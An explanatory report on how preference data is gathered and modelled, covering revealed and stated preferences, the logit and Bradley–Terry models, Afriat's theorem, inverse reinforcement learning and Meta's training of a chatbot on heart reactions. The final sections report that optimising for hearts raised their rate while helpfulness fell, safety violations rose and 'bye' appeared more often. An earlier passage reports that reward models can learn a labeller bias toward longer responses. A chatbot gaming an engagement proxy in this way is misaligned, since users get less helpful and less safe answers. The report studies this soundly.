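# What human preference data captures: actions, statements and rankings

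## What a preference is and three ways to observe one

Preference data is evidence about what people want. Economists use it to forecast demand and to value things that have no market price, such as clean rivers. Psychologists use it to study judgment, and AI developers use it to train chatbots and tailor answers to individual users. Most of it is of three kinds: records of what people do, their descriptions of what they want, and their rankings of options they are asked to compare.

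None of this evidence is itself a preference. In the economics of surveys, for example, researchers typically obtain data from which they may infer preferences, rather than the preferences themselves (Carson and Louviere, 2011, *A Common Nomenclature for Stated Preference Elicitation Approaches*).

### Preferences, rewards and choice sets

In economic theory a preference is a relation between two options. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of lecture slides that links the economics to machine learning, gives the standard definitions. a ≽ b means that the person likes a at least as much as b, and a ≻ b means that a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not. Economists call the relation rational if it is complete and transitive, whether or not the person wants sensible things. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive if a ≽ b and b ≽ c together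 imply a ≽ c. Someone who prefers a short summary to a medium one, the medium one to a long one, and the long one to the short one breaks transitivity.

For a finite set of options, a relation that meets both conditions can be represented by giving each option x a number u(x), so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Economists call u a utility function, and machine-learning researchers call it a reward function. This report uses "reward function" from here on.

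Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the short, medium and long summaries describe the same preference relation as rewards of 100, 2 and 1, since any transformation that keeps the order keeps the relation. This information is ordinal, meaning it shows which option is better but not by how much. Cardinal information shows both, and the classic way to get it is to offer gambles. For example, a researcher can set the reward of the short summary at 1 and of the long one at 0, then ask the person to choose between the medium summary for certain and a gamble that yields the short one with probability p and the long one otherwise. If the person is indifferent at p = 0.8, the medium summary has a reward of 0.8. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, but the person's choices now determine the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

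This method rests on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that people choose as if they were maximising the expected value of a single reward function if their preferences over gambles meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Lambert's lecture on how developers train chatbots, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, argues that the field relies on this theorem although essentially none of its conditions hold: people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the options are complex. The lecture supports this strong claim more with reasoning than with measurements. But there is a gap between the theorem and practice at least in data collection, since *Preferences and How to Learn Them* says its author knew of no training experiment with language models that measured preferences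 over gambles.

The choice set is the set of options that a person is taken to have chosen from, and a choice shows only how the person ranks the chosen option against the others in that set. A reader who takes a long summary when the screen shows no other has revealed no preference about length. In the simplest theory, the person picks the option with the highest reward in the choice set, so an analyst who gets the set wrong will also get the reward wrong. Survey designers face a version of this problem. Carson and Louviere remark that asking whether someone prefers a Rolls Royce to a Ferrari yields little of relevance if that person can afford neither.

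### Reward models and RLHF

A reward model is a network trained on preference data to estimate a reward function. For a chatbot, it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual training data as triples: a prompt, the response a labeller preferred, and the response the labeller rejected. Training adjusts the network until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones, so the scores reflect whatever influenced the labellers. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among these influences, along with the labeller's culture and the interface used. The same textbook adds that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, in which case the network learns to give longer responses higher scores.

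Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model for training. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF as the variant that learns from human feedback instead of relying on an engineer-written reward function. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard sequence: a pretrained model generates candidate outputs, people compare them in pairs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an optimisation algorithm changes the original model so that its outputs score higher. Rankings of more than two responses can be used in the same process because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, developers often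 convert a ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies.

### One user, three records

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize reports. The assistant shows a short summary with a button for a longer version, which the user opens. Later, the user types "keep it brief". Later still, the assistant shows a short and a long summary of one report side by side and asks which is better, and the user ranks the short one first.

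A system that learned from the click would write longer summaries, while one that learned from the sentence or the ranking would write shorter ones. Yet the user may still have been careful and sincere throughout. Perhaps the long version contained a figure they had to look up. By "brief", they may have meant brief by default, with detail on demand. And someone comparing two summaries of a report they have no use for may be judging which is better written rather than which they would want at work.

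The choice sets also differ. When the user clicked, the short summary was already on the screen, so the options were to read more or to stop. In the ranking, the options were the short summary and the long one. The statement came with no list of options, so anyone learning from it must decide which summaries count as brief. Formal work on this topic uses a grounding function to do so.

### Consequence and form

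Dividing preference data into actions, statements and rankings is useful, but it combines two distinctions. Responses differ in whether they have consequences for the person who gives them, and in whether they take the form of an act, a description, a score or an ordering. Actions differ from the other two mainly because they have consequences for the person, while statements and rankings differ from each other only in form. Common preference signals vary considerably in both consequences and form.

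| Signal | Form | Consequence for the person | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Act | Pays, and receives the good | Action data |
| Choice between two lotteries, one of which is paid out | Act (a pick between two options) | Receives the outcome | Action data |
| Click on the long summary | Act | Small: a page opens and takes time to read | Action data |
| Prompt such as "keep it brief" | Description | The next answers change | Stated preference |
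| Survey item on how much brevity matters, from 0 to 100 | Description in numbers | Usually none | Stated preference |
| Thumbs up or down | Score for one response | None at once; possibly some through later training | Rating |
| Paid annotator's comparison of two responses | Order | Usually none beyond the pay for the task | Ranking data |
| Survey question about which of two products one would buy | Order | None, unless the survey guides a decision | Ranking data |

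The prompt is the row that is hardest to classify. It is a statement in form, but the user who types it gets shorter answers as a result, a larger consequence than most annotators face from their comparisons. Researchers can also vary form and consequence independently. Carson and Louviere point out that a discrete choice experiment, in which people pick among options whose features the researcher varies, can use hypothetical or real choices. *Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods* reports a study in which seven separate samples of people valued the same good, one through an actual purchase and six through different hypothetical choice formats. A difference between the purchase and one hypothetical format could come from the money or from the wording of the question. Having six hypothetical formats helps separate the two, because differences among them cannot come from money changing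 hands.

The consequences of an answer are also a matter of degree and depend on what the person believes. *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* urges economists to think of surveys as a source of "revealed" preference information, arguing that governments and firms use survey results in decisions, so respondents should treat an answer as a chance to influence those decisions. By the same argument, a thumbs-up has consequences for a user who believes it will change the assistant. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that thumbs ratings are optional, so the users who give them probably had a very good or very bad experience, unlike people who answer because a system asked them.

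Machine-learning taxonomies divide feedback by form much more finely than the table does, but they barely cover consequence. Metz and colleagues use nine dimensions, including whether the person evaluates, instructs or describes, and whether the feedback concerns one item or compares several. Kaufmann and colleagues use six. Neither list includes what the person stands to gain or lose. The closest is Kaufmann and colleagues' distinction between pedagogical feedback, which a person gives to teach the system, and literal feedback, which is a by-product of the person's efforts to get what they want. The click on the long summary is literal and the ranking is pedagogical. The two taxonomies also classify natural language differently. Kaufmann and colleagues class it as explicit feedback, while Metz and colleagues class it as implicit because a further model is needed to turn a sentence into a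 reward.

### Two meanings of "revealed"

Economists classify preference data mostly by whether the choices have real consequences. Louviere, Flynn and Carson define revealed preference data as coming from observing people in real markets, and stated preference data as coming from surveys. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, describe stated preference methods as "just asking" and count choices from hypothetical menus among them. By this definition, a full ranking of ten products in a questionnaire is a stated preference, and so is nearly all the preference data in RLHF. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, for example, describes annotators' comparisons of chatbot responses as stated preferences without further comment.

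Some AI papers use "revealed preference" for data that economists would call stated preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first rated how important various attributes of AI responses were to them, from 0 to 100, and then scored actual responses from 1 to 100. The paper treats the importance ratings as stated preferences and the response scores as revealed preferences. It also describes an earlier study, LiteraryTaste, in which 60 readers were each asked to choose between the texts in 100 pairs of creative writing, and these requested choices were treated as revealed preferences.

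In the AI usage, "revealed" means inferred from judgments of concrete cases rather than reported in the abstract, whether or not anything is at stake for the person. Chen and colleagues, for example, estimate how much weight a person gives to length or formatting from the pattern of that person's scores. Because the word is shared, a reader may wrongly apply a finding from the economics of real purchases to a comparison of survey scales with response scores. Some AI studies use the term differently. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) compare revealed preference from choice data with stated preference from prompts that people wrote. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the two terms to language models, distinguishing the principles the models give when asked from the decisions they make in detailed scenarios.

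From here on, we use the terms in the right-hand column of the table. Action data is a record of what a person did when the choice had consequences for them, and a revealed preference is one inferred from that record. A stated preference is a person's own description, in words or numbers, of what they want or would choose. Ranking data is the order a person gives to two or more options when asked, and the shortest such ranking is a pairwise comparison. A rating is a score for one option on a scale. We point out where an AI paper calls ratings or requested comparisons "revealed".

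### The logit choice rule

People do not always pick the option they like best. They misread, get tired, or waver between things of nearly equal value. Most of the models in this subject handle this with one assumption, the logit choice rule, which machine-learning papers also call Boltzmann rationality. It makes the chance of choosing option i from a choice set proportional to exp(β × reward of i):

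P(i) = exp(β·r_i) / Σ_j exp(β·r_j)

where the sum runs over every option j in the set. The number β, or beta, measures how reliably choices follow reward.

Suppose the short summary has a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1. At β = 1, the two terms are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the user picks the short summary with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. At β = 3, the probability rises to 95%. At β = 0, it is 50% whatever the rewards are, and as β grows, the user approaches the perfect chooser of the simple theory. For a given β, the probability of choosing either of two options depends only on the difference in their rewards. This two-option formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models on comparisons. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to whole rankings.

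One way to derive the rule is to suppose that the person adds a random error to each option's reward and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the result is exactly the logit formula.

That assumption about errors lets us infer a distance from the frequency of choices, even though each single choice is ordinal. Under the logit rule, 73% means that β times the gap in reward is 1, and 95% means that it is about 3. If the errors had a different shape, the same percentages would give different distances. The percentages also don't separate β from the gap. A user with β = 3 and a gap of 1 behaves exactly like a user with β = 1 and a gap of 3, so a 95% share may reflect a strong preference or a mild one that the user applies very consistently. If the choices come from many people, 73%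 could also mean that 73 people in a hundred firmly want short summaries and 27 firmly want long ones.

Under this rule, the odds between two options depend only on those two, whatever else is in the choice set. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is plainly wrong in some cases. If a short and a long summary have equal rewards, each gets 50%. If we then add a second short summary that differs from the first by a comma, the formula gives each of the three a third. The long summary drops from 50% to 33%, although a real user would presumably still want it half the time. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after a commuter who gains a second bus of another colour. The property also makes the rule convenient, because it lets an analyst break a choice among many options into pairs without losing information.

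## Inferring preferences from choices and behaviour

An analyst who has only action data must infer what people wanted from what they did. Economists have done this with purchases since the 1930s, and they know exactly when a list of purchases is consistent with a single reward function. Since about 2000, computer scientists have applied a similar idea to longer sequences of actions, such as the turns a driver makes while crossing a city. Both groups must assume something about how well people choose, and behaviour alone cannot confirm that assumption.

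### Samuelson's idea and the weak axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to infer preferences from purchases. A bundle is a list of quantities, such as one apple and two pears. If a buyer chooses bundle x when bundle y cost no more, the buyer reveals a preference for x over y. The method requires only prices and quantities. Isaac, in lecture notes on the theory, quotes Samuelson's hope of freeing the study of consumers "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". But Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson favoured ordinal reward functions from about mid-1938, and that the common picture of him as someone who wanted to abolish them is misleading.

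Samuelson also introduced the weak axiom of revealed preference, which states that a buyer who reveals a preference for x over y should never reveal a preference for y over x. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes the axiom as a test of the simplest form of reward maximisation.

Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a buyer takes one apple and two pears, written (1,2). Later apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the buyer takes two apples and one pear, written (2,1).

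| Prices (apple, pear) | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) | Buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 5 | 4 | (1,2) |
| (2,1) | 4 | 5 | (2,1) |

Each time, the buyer spent 5 and passed over a bundle that cost 4. The two purchases therefore reveal opposite preferences and violate the weak axiom.

No reward function u that rises with quantity can produce both choices. At the first prices, the buyer took one apple and two pears, (1,2), but could have bought (2,1) and spent the remaining 1 on a third apple, so u(1,2) ≥ u(3,1) > u(2,1). At the later prices, the buyer took (2,1) but could have bought (1,2) and a third pear, so u(2,1) ≥ u(1,3) > u(1,2), which contradicts the first result.

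This buyer bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. They may have read a high price as a sign of quality, changed their mind about pears, or made a mistake. Or perhaps two people with different tastes took turns shopping. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household purchases often fail tests that treat the household as one person, and that economists responded by modelling a household as several people who bargain.

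### Cycles and Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time, so a buyer can pass it and still go round in a circle. Suppose someone buys one piece of fruit a day at these prices:

| Day | Apple | Pear | Plum | Buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Pear |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Plum |

The buyer's choices reveal a preference for the apple over the pear, the pear over the plum, and the plum over the apple. Yet no two days' choices contradict each other. For example, on day 2 the apple cost more than the buyer spent, so choosing the pear reveals nothing about how the buyer ranks the apple.

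In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cycles with the strong axiom of revealed preference. Most applied work now uses a slightly weaker condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define GARP as forbidding any chain in which the buyer reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂, for x₂ over x₃ and so on up to x_K, and then takes x_K at a time when x₁ is strictly cheaper. Because a violation requires x₁ to be strictly cheaper, a buyer who is indifferent between two bundles of equal cost can take one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without violating GARP.

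Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist could observe what a buyer would choose at every possible set of prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat studied the realistic case, in which the economist has only a finite list of purchases. He proved that some continuous, concave and strictly increasing reward function explains the list if and only if the list satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less reward.

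The theorem also gives a practical test. Let p^t be the prices and x^t the bundle at purchase t. The list satisfies GARP exactly when there is a number u^t and a positive number λ^t for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u^s ≤ u^t + λ^t × p^t·(x^s − x^t)

Here u^t is the reward of the bundle taken at t, and λ^t is what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer then. The term p^t·(x^s − x^t) is how much more bundle s would have cost at the prices of t. So the reward of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most what the extra money was worth. For the first fruit buyer, the extra cost is 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions, so the inequalities become u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − λ². Since both λs are positive, each bundle would need a lower reward than the other, which is impossible. A computer can check thousands of such inequalities with linear programming, a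 standard method for problems with linear constraints.

When the inequalities have a solution, they yield a reward function directly:

U(x) = the smallest value, over all purchases t, of u^t + λ^t × p^t·(x − x^t)

Suppose a more consistent buyer takes three apples and one pear at prices (1,2), and one apple and three pears at prices (2,1). Each bundle costs 5, and the other would have cost 7. With both λs set to 1, the inequalities hold if u¹ and u² are both 0, or if either one is 1 and the other is 0. The purchases therefore fit a buyer who values the bundles equally or who prefers either one. More purchases at other prices would narrow the range of possible preferences. Afriat's theorem guarantees that a reward function exists for consistent data, but not that it is unique.

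Real buyers rarely satisfy GARP perfectly, so economists also measure how badly they fail. In 1973, Afriat proposed counting a bundle as passed over only if it cost no more than some fraction e of what the buyer spent. The highest e that removes every contradiction measures the buyer's consistency. For the first fruit buyer it is 0.8, so the purchases make sense if we allow that the buyer may waste up to a fifth of the money.

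### What a consistent record leaves open

A buyer can pass GARP and still choose badly. Someone who misreads the same label every week will consistently buy the wrong yoghurt. The strictness of the test also depends on what the analyst counts as better. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who faces two equally likely outcomes, which we can call heads and tails. A claim that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a claim that pays 1 on tails costs 1. The buyer spends 2 on one heads claim, although the same money would have bought two tails claims and so an equal chance of twice the payout. The buyer still passes, because a single purchase cannot violate GARP. The buyer fails only if the analyst also requires that a lottery with uniformly better odds be assigned a higher reward.

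Some requirement of this kind is always necessary. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a reward function that gives every option the same number explains any data, because someone who is indifferent to everything might choose anything. For groceries, economists exclude such a function by assuming that people prefer more to less. A log of which summaries a user opened has no prices, and not everyone prefers a longer summary. The mathematics extends to such data, as Dziewulski and colleagues explain, but the analyst must first supply an ordering that the reward function has to respect.

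### From single choices to sequences

An economist can treat a purchase as a complete choice, but a driver's left turn makes sense only as part of a route. Inverse reinforcement learning handles actions like the turn, which belong to a longer sequence. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning by inferring a reward function from behaviour, so people don't have to write one by hand.

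The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (places on a map, say), the actions available in each, and the probabilities of reaching each next state after an action. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are many, including the one that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because, as with the indifferent shopper, no outcome is better than any other.

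Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for an analyst who knows the whole policy and a third for one who has seen only a finite number of paths. To choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, they suggested the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Linear programming can find this function efficiently, but the behaviour gives no reason to assume a wide margin, since a driver may care very little which of two roads they take. The rule can also fail when people make errors, because there may then be no reward function that makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

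### Building a likelihood over paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for errors by making every path possible and better paths more probable. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe each path by its features, such as the miles of motorway it includes and the number of left turns.
2. Give each feature a weight. The reward of a path is the sum of its feature counts multiplied by their weights.
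3. Turn rewards into probabilities by making the chance of each path proportional to exp(reward). This is the logit choice rule applied to whole paths, with beta absorbed into the weights.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the paths that people actually took to get the likelihood of the data, and adjust the weights until it is as high as possible.

The third step comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the observed trips. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most spread-out of these, because it makes some paths more probable than others only as far as the counts require. The fourth step stops when the model's expected feature counts equal the observed averages.

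Suppose three routes to a station are alike except that they contain zero, one and two hard left turns. Over ten trips, a driver takes them seven times, twice and once, for an average of 0.4 hard lefts per trip. With no penalty for hard lefts, the model gives each route a third of the trips and predicts an average of 1, which is far too high. With a penalty of 1 per hard left, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the predicted average falls to 0.42. A penalty of about 1.06 lowers it to 0.40, which matches the driver's average, so the fitting stops. The reward function inferred from the trips is therefore minus 1.06 for each hard left.

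A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination. At each junction, it adds up the weights of all the paths that leave by each exit. It then works forwards from the start to calculate how often the model's routes would include each road.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks they collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path by road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to fit a single set of weights for all the drivers, then tested it on the other 7,403.

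Given the start and end of a test trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. At least 90% of the distance matched on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model.

The model clearly predicted better than the fastest-route rule, but its weights may not be the drivers' preferences. The fastest-route model estimated time from road speeds alone, so part of the gain may come from the delay that turns cause rather than from any dislike of turning. A taxi driver may also be following the passenger's instructions. Ziebart and colleagues note that if reward is linear in the features, a learner that matches the driver's feature counts does as well as the driver, whatever the driver's true weights are. A model can therefore imitate someone well without having found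 what that person values.

### Keeping several reward functions in play

An analyst can assign a probability to each candidate reward function instead of choosing one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir showed how to do this by combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions.

In a simplified version of the driver example, the driver's penalty for a hard left is either 0 or 1, and both values are equally likely at the outset. The driver takes the route without hard lefts with a probability of 33% if the penalty is 0 and 67% if it is 1. After we observe one such trip, the odds are about two to one that the driver dislikes hard lefts, and after two they are about four to one. If every available route had the same number of hard lefts, the odds would stay at one to one however many trips we observed. The Bayesian version shows that we have learned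 nothing about the penalty in that case, which a single fitted number can hide.

The Bayesian work also builds its likelihood differently, applying the logit rule at each junction instead of to whole paths. It scores each exit by the best total reward still obtainable after taking it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. The driver faces two equally good exits at the first junction, so the junction-by-junction model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the whole-path model gives each a third.

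Ziebart and colleagues consider the uneven split a flaw, partly because the predicted shares change on the return trip from B to A. But the even split also has a weakness when the two overlapping routes differ by only one side street, since a driver may well think of them as one route. This is the red bus/blue bus problem again. On the Pittsburgh trips, the junction-by-junction model matched 77.3% of the distance, only 1.5 percentage points less than the whole-path model.

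### Separating what people want from their errors

All these methods fix in advance how a reward function turns into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an analyst could learn this mapping from behaviour as well, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the mapping the planner, a rule p that takes a reward function R and produces a policy p(R). The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and confusion. The analyst observes only the policy and wants to recover both p and R.

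For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Give −p the reward function −R, and the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R)

A planner that always maximizes reward R acts exactly like one that always minimizes reward −R. For example, a user who opens every long summary may want detail and choose well, or want brevity and choose wrongly every time. The second explanation seems absurd to us, but the clicks fit both equally well.

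Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this using a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the observed policy. They also show that an agent that tries to serve the person without knowing the reward function cannot avoid the risk of a large loss. Whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

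More observation does not resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which remains even if the analyst has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, does not change which policy is best, and some further ambiguities disappear if the analyst can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments.

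Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, does not identify a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner p and a reward function R together. By this measure the reversed pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), because a program needs only a few extra symbols to flip two signs. Some useless explanations are simpler still. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the immediate reward, which implies that nobody ever makes a mistake.

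A realistic account has to be longer because it must also describe people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, the pull of irrelevant numbers on judgment, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about length is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann label its conclusion a conjecture. The sign-flipping argument does not depend on it and requires only a programming language in which reversing a sign adds little code.

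### Choices that rest on false beliefs

People choose according to what they expect to happen, and their expectations can be wrong. A driver who has never heard of a new bypass will keep using the old road, and a model that assumes the driver knows about the bypass will infer that they dislike it. The driver's planning is sound, but the choice is misleading evidence of their preference because it rests on a mistaken belief about which roads exist.

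The user who opened the long summary was looking for a figure. Let q be the chance the user gives the long version of containing the figure, v the reward from finding it and c the effort of reading, on the same scale as v. The user opens the long version if q × v > c. If c is 3 and q is 0.6, opening it implies only that v is more than 5. But if the figure appears in one long summary in ten, and the analyst assumes that the user knows this, the analyst will take q to be 0.1 and conclude that v is more than 30.

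The choice depends only on the product of q, the user's confidence of finding the figure, and v, its value to them. A user who is confident of finding a mildly useful figure can therefore act like one who has little hope of finding a vital one. This ambiguity matters most when the system's behaviour changes. If the assistant begins to mark which summaries contain the figure, both users will have accurate beliefs, and an analyst who confused confidence with value will predict the wrong clicks.

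Changed beliefs can also look like inconsistent preferences. If the fruit buyer heard between the two visits that the shop's pears were bruised, the purchases would violate the weak axiom although the buyer's tastes never changed. A GARP test cannot detect a false belief that stays the same.

### Assumptions, further data and models of bias

The standard reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to assume that people are approximately rational, as the logit rule does. The rule multiplies beta by reward, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. The analyst excludes the reversed explanation by requiring that beta not be negative, which assumes that people tend towards what they want and not away from it. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but no record of behaviour could establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative.

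The logit rule helps much less with ordinary biases, because it treats errors as random and systematic errors don't average out over many choices. For example, a user who always forgets that the assistant can produce tables might make a thousand requests for plain text. A logit model fitted to those requests would wrongly indicate that the user dislikes tables, and more data of the same kind would make that result look more certain.

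Other kinds of data can help. An experimenter can pay people for points in a game, so that the reward function is largely known, and learn from their play how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that trains a model of the planner in this supervised way. Analysts who apply the model elsewhere must assume that people make the same kinds of errors outside the game. To account for people's beliefs, the analyst can ask them what they expected, or tell them the true odds before they choose. The analyst can also ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such judgments are unstable. Even the order of the questions can change people's answers about their own values.

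Another approach is to model a known bias and estimate it together with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues on short-sighted planning and on hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In a common formula, a reward r that arrives after d days is worth r / (1 + kd) today. With k = 1, a reward of 6 now is worth more than a reward of 10 tomorrow, which is worth 10/2 = 5. Viewed from ten days earlier, the same two rewards are worth 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and 10/12 ≈ 0.83, so the person plans to wait for the 10 but later takes the 6. Under a logit model with consistent discounting, either the plan or the reversal would have to be due to chance. The hyperbolic model explains both with one reward function and one value of k, and a predictable pattern of reversals is good evidence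 for it.

The reversals still don't show which of the two choices was the mistake. Most people would say the plan was right and call the reversal weakness of will, but someone else might say the person discovered in the moment what they really wanted. People often agree when they make such judgments about each other, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share assumptions about what is reasonable. They suggest that building a small set of these assumptions into the model might let an analyst infer the rest from behaviour.

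## Training on what users do with a deployed system

An assistant in daily use produces a continuous record of how users react to responses, ask for changes, abandon conversations and come back the next day. This record is cheap to collect, and it comes from people doing their own tasks instead of annotators following a guideline. However, when developers train on a signal from this record, they change the responses that users see next, and the signal may then no longer indicate what it did before. Economists who study purchases or taxi routes do not have this problem, because their analysis does not change the options that shoppers or drivers have.

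The record of how people use a deployed system includes actions, such as coming back the next day; ratings, such as a heart or a thumbs-up; and stated preferences, such as a follow-up message that reads "shorter, please". AI papers often group all three as "user feedback" or "implicit feedback".

### From heart reactions to a reward model

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the whole process at Meta, whose Meta AI chatbot lets users press on a response and attach a heart. It has four steps:

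1. Choose a signal that is common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.
2. Label each logged response 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if not.
3. Fit a reward model, which Meta calls P[Love], that takes the conversation and a response and estimates the probability of a heart.
4. Train the chatbot to write responses that score well on P[Love], while also rewarding helpfulness and safety.

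For the first step, Meta measured long-term satisfaction by retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of retention, after adjusting for how much the person used the chatbot that day. If half of users normally stay, retention would rise from 50% to about 52%. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a higher rate of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and a sociable person might both give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the responses were like.

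Most of the assumptions enter at the second step. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the label 0 covers users who were disappointed, users who were indifferent, and users who were delighted but never use emoji. Meta built a training set of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the reward model had enough positive examples to learn from.

Giving a heart also involves no comparison between responses. In ordinary reward-model data, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain the preference. A heart belongs to one response in one conversation, and the user may have been pleased by something earlier in it. Han and colleagues tested the effect of removing the comparison on a public dataset of paired responses. They randomly discarded one response from each pair, labelled the remaining ones 1 or 0, and trained a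 model on them. Its accuracy at picking the preferred response in new pairs was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. This is good evidence that removing the comparison lowers accuracy only slightly when there is plenty of data. But annotators had judged every response in that dataset, so the test doesn't show what happens when 99.9% of the labels come from users not giving a heart.

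P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given a random response that received a heart and a random one that did not, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Meta also used it to score ten earlier versions of its chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when each version went live. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the score, alongside other checks, to screen new versions before release. However, Meta had not directly optimised any of these versions for hearts, and a proxy is less reliable once developers train a system to raise it.

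### What happened when Meta optimised for hearts

For the fourth step, Meta trained three versions of its Llama 3 70B language model. Responses were scored with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model, 0.3 on a safety reward model, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on P[Love], depending on the version. Meta had trained the helpfulness and safety models on annotators' comparisons. At each training step, the model generated four responses to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Meta then randomly assigned users to a version and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

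| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Live heart rate against baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so gains of 9.7% and 28% amount to roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Han and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version's gain. The true uncertainty is larger, because their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned users to versions and one enthusiastic user can send many prompts. The 28% gain would probably still be distinguishable from zero after a correction, but the 9.7% gain might not.

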